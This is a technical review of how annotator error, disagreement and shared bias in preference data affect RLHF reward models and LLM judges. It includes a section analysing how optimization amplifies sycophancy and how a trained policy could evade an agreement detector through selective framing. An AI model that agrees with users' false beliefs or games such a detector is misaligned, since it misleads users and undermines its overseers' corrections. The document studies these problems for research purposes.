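Suppose crowdworkers wrongly prefer model A's confident answers on ten medical questions and model B's on ten coding questions. The errors cancel in the models' win rates, but all twenty labels are still wrong, and they train the reward model to favour confident answers.

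If the errors are random, some of them also cancel out within the reward model, because it learns from many similar pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives weak evidence of this. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Jha trained no reward models and only conjectures about the effect on them.

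### Which people LLM judges agree with

Jha did test three LLM judges, which also make one decision per pair. All three were openly available models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google. Each judged 2,500 MultiPref comparisons twice, once with the answers in each order. The agreement figures below cover only the comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Verdicts reversed by swapping the order |
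|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The evidence for this is moderate, because the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when Jha included every comparison, and the confidence intervals for two of the judges reached zero. An earlier run with the smaller Qwen model, on half as many comparisons, showed no clear difference.

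Technical choices also had larger effects than the choice of human group. Besides the effect of order, Jha found that when only the required reply format changed, a judge agreed with its own earlier verdict on just 47.2% of 500 comparisons.

Jha could not explain the preference for the crowd's labels. If noise in the labels had been hiding a stronger effect, the most consistent judge should have shown the largest difference, but it showed the smallest. Another possible explanation is that the judges were themselves trained on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no information about their training data and could not test this.

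Yan and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4. On 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the two groups of annotators had disagreed on them, GPT-4 matched the trained in-house annotators 64% of the time and the hired public 44% of the time. The sample is small, and the two studies chose their experts differently. Yan and colleagues' experts were trained in annotation, while MultiPref's had a graduate degree in the relevant field. Still, the two results suggest that LLM judges don't generally agree more with crowdworkers than with experts, and that a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" means little unless it specifies which humans.

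High agreement with the crowd's average does not prove that a judge is right, because averaging removes much of the workers' random error but not their shared bias. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individual workers scored 0.320 against the average of the others, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.583 against the workers' average.

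### When agreement misleads

Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred answers with links that didn't work. The workers probably share this bias, since anyone who doesn't click the links is likely to make the same mistake.

It can also be unclear whether a shared preference is a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues found that annotators strongly preferred the first three sentences of a news article, copied word for word, to a human-written summary. They suspected that some annotators were mainly checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. But when Stiennon and colleagues later found the same preference and checked the comparisons by hand, they generally agreed with the annotators. A high kappa could have resulted from either a shared shortcut or poor human-written summaries.

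Low agreement is also ambiguous, because annotators can disagree without making mistakes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had mental-health experts assess AI answers and attributes their disagreements to different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't reconcile. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to factors such as style and unclear prompts, not to annotators' mistakes.

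In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues partly allowed for reasonable disagreement by keeping answers whose helpfulness scores differed by up to two points. They removed answers with larger differences, whether one annotator had been careless or all of them had thought carefully and reached different conclusions.

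## Repeat ratings and close reading: why annotators differ

An agreement rate doesn't show why two annotators chose different answers to the same prompt. One of them may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a factual error. They may want different things from a chatbot. Or they may have no settled preference and would choose differently tomorrow.

Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by reading disputed pairs closely, studying who the annotators are, and asking the same person to judge the same item again. Someone with a real preference should usually give the same verdict twice, while a slip or an improvised judgement often won't recur.

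### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, excluding those where nobody had a clear preference. They listed causes of disagreement from 100 pairs per dataset, and then three of them coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
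|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
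| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer went through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other imitated its command line and waited for input, both of which are sensible readings of the request.

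Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. The coding only partly supports this, because they inferred the causes from the answers and not from the annotators' reasons. Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length, so a tired annotator's random click on the necklace pair would look like a disagreement about length. A stronger test would code pairs on which annotators agreed and check whether differences in length are rarer there. The three coders also agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

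*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the answers, which offers some evidence of what they do before they disagree. Those who agreed with each other had more often reread the text, which suggests that some disagreements come from careless reading. Those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more often, which looks more like indecision. Neither result proves a cause, since a difficult pair could make people both hesitate and disagree.

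Indecision can also be reasonable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each prompt and three answers to three raters, who could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of 107 prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two raters.

### How reward models and LLM judges treat disputed pairs

If annotators are evenly split on a pair, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both answers the same score. But developers who collect several labels often train only on the majority's choice, which treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and evaluating them on 500 unseen examples per dataset.

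One of these models learned to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed on the winner and 0.86 points apart where most called a tie. The gap was 1.22 points on disputed pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. That is 85% of the gap on agreed pairs, so a policy trained on such scores gets nearly as much reward for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

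Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't solve the problem. With the ordinary reward models, a randomly chosen disputed pair had a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen undisputed one only 40–49% of the time, slightly below chance, so a small gap wasn't a sign of dispute.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer, in the form of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between two such scores gives a probability for each possible label. A difference of less than half a point counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the means and spreads until these probabilities match how the annotators actually divided. To find disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues then compute

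$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

where λ is a weight chosen on separate examples. A low value means that the averages are close compared with the spreads, so people are likely to disagree.

This model chose the preferred answer about as often as a standard one on MultiPref (66.4% against 66.3%). It ranked disputed pairs correctly 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicts how many annotators will give each of the five scores reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These are improvements, but a developer who used either model to filter out disputed pairs would still miss many of them and lose many good ones. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the new scores, so they don't show whether a chatbot would behave differently.

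The LLM judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner about as often on disputed MultiPref pairs (74%) as on agreed ones (73%), but on only 43% of those that annotators had called a tie. Zhang and colleagues also used their five-score model to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an LLM judge. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. On six unclear prompts, one of the models asked the user what they meant and lost five times, so choosing models by such a test favours those that guess over those that ask.

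### Differences that belong to the person

Datasets that record who gave each rating provide better evidence of lasting differences between annotators. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries chat with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers deliberately gave them no definition of a good answer and encouraged them to raise controversial topics.

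Almost everyone wanted factual answers, but participants disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their own values. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of this at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Their ratings also differed when they asked much the same question, such as whether God exists. In the US sample, even the best-liked model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they compared it with three others. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, but whichever single model everyone was given, most people would prefer an alternative.

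The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), covers judgements of harm. In it, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, on which people were likely to disagree. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

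Li and colleagues point out that traits could never explain much of the total variation, because most of it is between prompts. They also found that safety models predicted ratings significantly better when adapted to the individual rater. People therefore seem to differ in lasting ways that the measured traits mostly don't capture, so recruiting a demographically balanced group wouldn't be enough to represent them. Some of the improvement may come from learning how strictly each person uses the scale rather than what they value.

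### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, provides the most direct test of how stable preference labels are. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, though with so few comparisons the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. In many projects, different annotators agree with each other about as often, so a good part of their disagreement may not reflect differences between people. When participants had rated an answer only "slightly better", their choices were so unstable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

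People may be more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. In 24 repeated judgements, they gave the same rating 19 times for similarity of meaning and 16 times for overall similarity, and the average change was at most a third of a point.

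In 1964 Philip Converse found that many survey respondents who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random replies. He called these non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion but give one anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A person with a constructed preference, by contrast, does weigh real considerations, but forms the judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so a change of wording can change the result. For example, a treatment attracts more support when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate.

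Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One participant rated a model's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive.

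Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for an answer that merely repeated the prompt, and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion. These proportions are weak evidence about causes because the coders decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. This helps explain why they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and other pleasantries as non-attitudes.

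Carelessness could also explain more than those four cases. In four of the nine examples Ghafouri and colleagues print, one of the scores is exactly 50, which may mean some people never moved the slider. PRISM also showed participants two answers from the same model side by side after the first turn of a conversation, so some of the "repeated" ratings may come from one screen rather than from separate occasions.

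Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such contradictions are. In a wider set of 683 near-identical pairs, 20% of the scores differed by at least 15 points. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 55%, for about 44,000 pairs, but these seem to match only on the prompt. They would therefore include different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

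### When the wording changes

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. On the three pairs they considered equivalent in meaning, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

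Two of the pairs show the difference between random noise and shared bias. On a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points, but in both directions, so the average hardly moved (48 and 49). On the reactor pair, 24% changed their score by that much, and the average fell from 80 to 65. Hiring more annotators would average out the changes on the app pair, but the drop on the reactor pair would remain.

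That drop is a mistake only if the reactor prompts are equivalent, and one researcher decided that they were. Some annotators may have noticed a real difference, since "Maximize reactor power output" could suggest a reckless engineer and "ignoring alarms" a saboteur.

In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse. In 7.9% of 392 comparisons, the annotator rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Carelessness seems a more plausible explanation for those scores than the rater's values.

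In response to the suggestion that annotators were careless, Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and remain among annotators who passed attention checks. This makes it unlikely that a few inattentive people caused all the inconsistencies, but it doesn't rule out lapses by people who are usually careful.

### Do strict raters only look consistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent annotators bias safety judgements. They measured how inconsistent each annotator in PluriHarms was and split them at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and labelling a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

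According to the main text, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped this verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix supports a figure of 11%. Panels drawn only from the consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts. Panels drawn only from the inconsistent half did so on 11 prompts, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Some verdicts would also flip with any change of panel, because Li and colleagues had chosen so many borderline prompts.

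A larger problem is what the measure captures. For annotator *a* and a theme *t*, such as self-harm or privacy, it is

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of a random set of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A low value on this measure means the person rates prompts on the same theme more alike than random prompts. The measure doesn't use repeated ratings. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms by writing versions of each request that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so two prompts on the same theme may deserve very different scores. An annotator who carefully distinguishes them can be scored as inconsistent.

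A ceiling effect could also make strict raters look consistent. Dividing by the rater's own baseline variance corrects for this in the simplest case, where someone rates everything between 90 and 100, because both variances are small and the ratio is unaffected. It doesn't help when only the serious themes reach the top of the scale.

Two people with perfectly stable views could rank ten prompts in the same order and still differ in measured consistency. Suppose the strict one gives 100 to all five prompts about self-harm and between 50 and 90 to five milder ones, while the lenient one gives 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to the prompts about self-harm and 0 to the milder ones. On self-harm, the strict rater's inconsistency is zero and the lenient rater's is about 0.7. On mild themes, the lenient rater would look more consistent, so the overall effect depends on how many themes are serious. The link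 between consistency and strictness may be real, but at least part of it could come from how the ratio is calculated. Repeated ratings of the same prompts would settle this.

Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the objection that a more flexible statistical model, such as one that gives each annotator their own error rate, could treat all this as noise. They reply that a response with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and that errors leaning towards leniency don't behave like ordinary noise. The first point holds despite the doubts about their measure, but the second depends on that measure. They leave open how common the problem is in commercial datasets and did not test whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

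### Could strain change what annotators prefer?

Annotators' judgments might also change with their mental state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation and delay practical advice. Annotators at the same contractor often share working conditions, so many of them could shift in the same direction.

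A small shift in some annotators' choices could have a larger effect on the trained model. Suppose a fifth of labels come from strained annotators, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. If the choice would otherwise be even, that answer's overall share rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the validating answer 0.12 points higher. With a β of 0.1 in the training objective, that advantage would multiply the answer's odds by about 3.3.

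These inputs are invented, and nobody has tested the hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite comes mainly from content moderation, not preference labelling. Their central prediction is that annotators increasingly prefer answers that validate the user as they see more distressing material, but only companies have the records needed to check this. Their planned pilot would compare the emotional style of three versions of Tülu 3 8B on 200 prompts. It would show whether they can measure that style reliably, but not whether strained annotators caused it.

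### Matching the remedy to the cause

A second opinion, a majority vote or more time per task can help when an annotator mislabels an answer because they missed an error. They don't resolve lasting differences of taste. With enough votes, a developer can learn whether more people prefer the long answer about necklaces or the short one, but training on the result still gives the minority an answer they like less. The developer could instead adapt the model to each user or openly choose a policy, such as asking for clarification when a prompt is unclear.

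When people have no settled preference, training the model on their labels would only teach it their passing reactions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving greetings and similar exchanges out of preference data, letting annotators answer "unsure", and replacing broad questions with narrower ones about accuracy or completeness. They would keep some unstable labels. A person who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it if the variation doesn't come from something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers.

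To help find out why annotators disagree, developers can show each annotator some items twice and check whether the answers match. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project at 50 cents a label would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats won't reveal annotators who define "helpful" differently from one another but apply their own definitions consistently. To find those, a developer would have to ask annotators how they interpret the question.

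## Theory: random errors weaken the training signal, shared errors redirect it

When an annotator picks the wrong answer, the effect on training depends largely on whether other annotators make the same mistake, whatever the cause. We can see why by considering a single pair of answers.

### Random flips

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability *P*, and misclicks then reverse a share *e* of all labels at random. A label favours A either because someone preferred A and the label survived, or because someone preferred B and the label flipped:

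$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

With *P* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.2, A wins 68% of comparisons instead of 80%. In the Bradley–Terry model the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A still scores higher, as it does for any *e* below one half, so training against the reward model pushes in the right direction but less strongly. With a penalty weight of 0.5 on moving away from the starting policy, the true gap would multiply A's odds relative to B by 16, and the reduced gap multiplies them by 4.5.

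Randomly flipped labels shrink large reward gaps the most. If a fifth of labels are flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, however bad the alternative. An answer that is preferred 99% of the time should lead by a reward gap of 4.60, but with these flips the gap is only 1.35, so the reward model understates how much worse a terrible answer is.

This uneven shrinkage can even reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose A's true score is 3.0, B's is 2.9, and a poor answer C's is 0. Annotators compare A directly with C, but they compare B only with D, a middling answer that scores 1.5, and then compare D with C. If 20% of the labels are flipped, A's measured lead over C is 1.22. The two smaller gaps, from B to D and from D to C, shrink less and add up to 1.56, so B ranks above A. Such reversals require near-ties and an unfavourable set of comparisons.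 *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a more reassuring general result that training a reward model to match the order in noisy labels also improves its match with the true order, with high probability.

More labels help against random flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed a version of DPO that corrects for flips. They proved that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows no faster than

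$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of adjustable parameters and *n* the number of labels. To keep this bound where it would be without flips, a developer needs 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50% no number is enough. The proof assumes a simplified policy and a single flip rate that the developer knows.

A developer who knows *e* can recover the true preference by inverting the formula: (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8. Without this correction, extra labels only make the estimated gap settle more precisely at 0.75. Several training methods build on the correction, and researchers have also flipped labels on purpose to measure how much the errors harm real models.

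### Hurried annotators who make the same mistake

Now suppose a user's prompt contains a false belief. One answer corrects it and the other warmly agrees. Careful annotators check the claim and pick the correction 90% of the time. Hurried annotators go by tone and pick it only 20% of the time. If hurried annotators supply 60% of the labels, the correction's share of wins is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

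The wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one, 52 to 48. These rates are invented, but they show why collecting more labels can make a majority vote less accurate. The table gives the chance that the vote picks the correct answer if each label comes from a different, randomly chosen annotator.

| Number of labels | Random flips (correct answer wins 68%) | Hurried majority (correct answer wins 48%) |
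|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 48% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | below 0.01% |

How hurried annotators choose matters more than how many of them there are. If the same 60% clicked at random, the correction would still win 66% of comparisons. If they lean towards the agreeable answer, that answer wins a majority of comparisons once they supply more than 57% of the labels.

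Agreement statistics wouldn't reveal the problem. In this example, two randomly chosen annotators agree half the time, as they would if everyone were tossing coins. If all the annotators were hurried, agreement would rise to 68% even though 80% of the labels were wrong.

### How optimization enlarges a small tilt

A 52 to 48 result corresponds to a score gap of just 0.08. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training turns a gap like this into a change in behaviour. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief the user has stated or implied, which excludes mistakes the model would make without that hint.

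They first take the reward model as given. Their β measures optimization pressure and is the reciprocal of the penalty weight in the usual RLHF objective, so their β of 10 is a penalty weight of 0.1. In this notation, the ideal policy weights each answer's starting probability by *e* to the power of β*r*. Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For any prompt, the change in the probability of agreement is then

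$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{trained}}(A=1) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{start}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's own answers. In words, training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when agreement goes together with a high exponential reward among the answers it already gives. This is an identity, so within the idealised set-up there are no exceptions.

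It also gives the size of the effect. If the starting model agrees with probability *p*, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of *e* to the power of β*r* over agreeing and correcting answers, the trained model agrees with probability

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.08 higher than every correction. At β = 10, *m*₁/*m*₀ is *e* to the power of 0.8, or about 2.2, which raises agreement from 30% to about 49%. Agreement would reach only 32% at β = 1, and 96% at β = 50.

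Shapira and colleagues add that the effect nearly disappears if the starting model hardly ever agrees with the belief, but this holds only at moderate pressure. With the same gap, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time goes to 2% at β = 10 but to 36% at β = 50.

Under weak pressure, *e* to the power of β*r* is close to 1 + β*r*, and the condition simplifies. Sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, a difference Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. For a whole set of prompts, they prove that a positive average covariance between agreement and reward guarantees an increase in sycophancy up to some level of pressure.

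Beyond that level, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth is excellent and scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, and its share rises from 30% to 31% at β = 0.1. At β = 1 its share falls to 7%, because the excellent corrections dominate. Similarly, a reward model that scores corrections higher on average could still produce a sycophantic policy if it gives a few flattering answers very high scores.

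The same reasoning applies to best-of-*N* selection, in which the model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The change in agreement is *N* times the covariance between *A* and *U*<sup>*N*−1</sup>, where *U* is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Because only the order of the scores matters, even a small gap can have a large effect. If the answers differed in score only by the 0.08 gap, picking the best of four would return an agreeing answer 76% of the time. In practice, scores vary for many other reasons, so a gap this small would have much less effect.

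### From annotators' choices to a biased score

The tilt in the reward must come from somewhere, and Shapira and colleagues trace it to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

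Here *y*₁ agrees with the belief in prompt *x* and *y*₀ corrects it. If annotators' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the developer has unlimited labels, the mean reward gap equals *B*, so a 52 to 48 preference produces a gap of 0.08.

*B* can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the correction 55% of the time, and the tenth is clumsy and wins only 10% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 50.5% of comparisons overall, but *B* is −0.04, because a lopsided defeat counts for more in log-odds than a narrow win.

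A crowd that mixes careful and hurried annotators generally won't fit the Bradley–Terry model, even if each group does so on its own. For such cases Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result. The reward gap is at least

$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted preferences on these pairs, and all the preferences, real and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. For a tilt of 0.08, this guarantees a positive gap only if the predictions are off by less than two percentage points on average. The guarantee therefore covers strong biases much better than the marginal one in the example.

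The bias that *B* measures favours whatever the user seems to believe, so *B* can be positive both for prompts where the user asserts a claim and for prompts where the user denies it. Balancing the dataset between the two sides of a debate would not remove this bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might have this bias because agreement can feel kinder or more supportive, or because annotators may share the user's false belief. If shared beliefs are a major cause, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They conjecture that it is worse, but haven't tested this. Chatbot users who click to rate answers are judging responses to their own prompts, and user feedback played a part in the ChatGPT update of April 2025.

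### A penalty on agreement

If the annotators' bias is hard to remove, a developer could correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by KL divergence, that agrees with the belief no more often than the starting model did. There is exactly one, and its penalty is

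$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example λ\* is 0.08, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 30%. The penalty doesn't push agreement any lower because it is only meant to stop training from making the starting model worse. Calculating a different penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting level. Agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

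The penalty depends on a detector that recognises agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues mention LLM judges, small trained classifiers and readings of the model's internal activity. They warn that any of these will make errors that the policy can learn to exploit, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing instead of agreeing openly. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, and anyone who can reliably tell that could also correct the labels.

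Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one remains untested.

### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

To find out how often reward models favour agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They turned these into prompts in which a user either suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three openly available reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the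 answers.

The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30–40% they gave the agreeing answers the higher average score. The share was similar for all three models and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The answers written to support the user may also have sounded more confident or encouraging than the other set, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or emotional tone. Some of the tilt could therefore be a preference for that style.

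They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour under best-of-*N* selection. Larger values of *N* made the selected answers more sycophantic where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it had favoured correction. The answers came from a different language model than the one used to measure the tilt, so the tilt wasn't peculiar to one model's writing. But the result is unsurprising, because the same reward model was used both to measure the tilt and to select the answers. Shapira and colleagues also compared one model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards.

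None of these experiments measured the annotators. The reward models learned from human comparisons, but a small reward model may also favour a false answer because it fails to detect the error. The experiments therefore support the claim that optimization amplifies a biased reward, but the claim that biased annotators produce that reward rests on the mathematical argument. That argument assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and perfect optimization.

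### Can preference data be repaired?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) takes results like these as evidence of a fault in the method itself: "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem". Cheng argues that what makes an answer better depends on the user, the situation and many interacting qualities. A choice between two answers loses most of this information, but agreement with the user is simple enough to survive as a sign of quality. Cheng sees prohibitions as different because each one can be checked separately, and adding more steadily narrows what the model may do. Cheng would therefore ask annotators what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better.

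Cheng is right that quantity alone doesn't help, as the hurried annotators show. But the same example counts against the stronger claim. If only the careful annotators had answered the same pairwise question, the correction would have won 90% of comparisons, a gap of 2.2 in the right direction. Hurried annotators who don't check a claim would probably also leave it out if asked to list errors. Shapira and colleagues' results are also conditional, because the bias *B* can have either sign, and on most of their prompts the reward favoured the correction.

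Cheng's position paper contains no new experiments. One of its main pieces of evidence is that penalising wrong solutions works about as well as full reinforcement learning in mathematics. An answer key identifies the errors there, so this is weak evidence about fallible annotators. Cheng also concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive preferences.

Statisticians can make consistent errors useful by modelling the annotators as well as the answers. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in their review, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, that a majority vote assumes annotators are equally reliable and err independently. Since Dawid and Skene's work in the 1970s, researchers have instead estimated how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. If a developer knew that an annotator picks the wrong one of two answers 80% of the time, each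 of that annotator's choices would be evidence for the other answer, at odds of four to one.

For comparisons, one can give each annotator *k* a trust value α<sub>k</sub>:

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big)$$

A value of 1 describes an ordinary Bradley–Terry annotator, 0 one who clicks at random, and −1 one who systematically prefers the worse answer. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal et al., 2026) estimates these values together with the scores, without gold labels. The paper tests the method on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces is older. With simulated spammers added to make up 44% of the workers, methods that estimate each worker's reliability stayed much more accurate than plain Bradley–Terry. On the original data, accuracy rose only from 79.01% to 79.21%, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed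 easy questions.

However, one can't tell from the labels alone whether the 60% or the 40% are wrong, because the formula gives exactly the same probabilities if one reverses the sign of every score and every trust value.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) resolves this by starting from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who preferred the worse option, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs, but it failed in all 200 when those numbers were reversed. If applied to the hurried annotators, it would start from the 52 to 48 verdict and learn to reverse the careful minority's labels.

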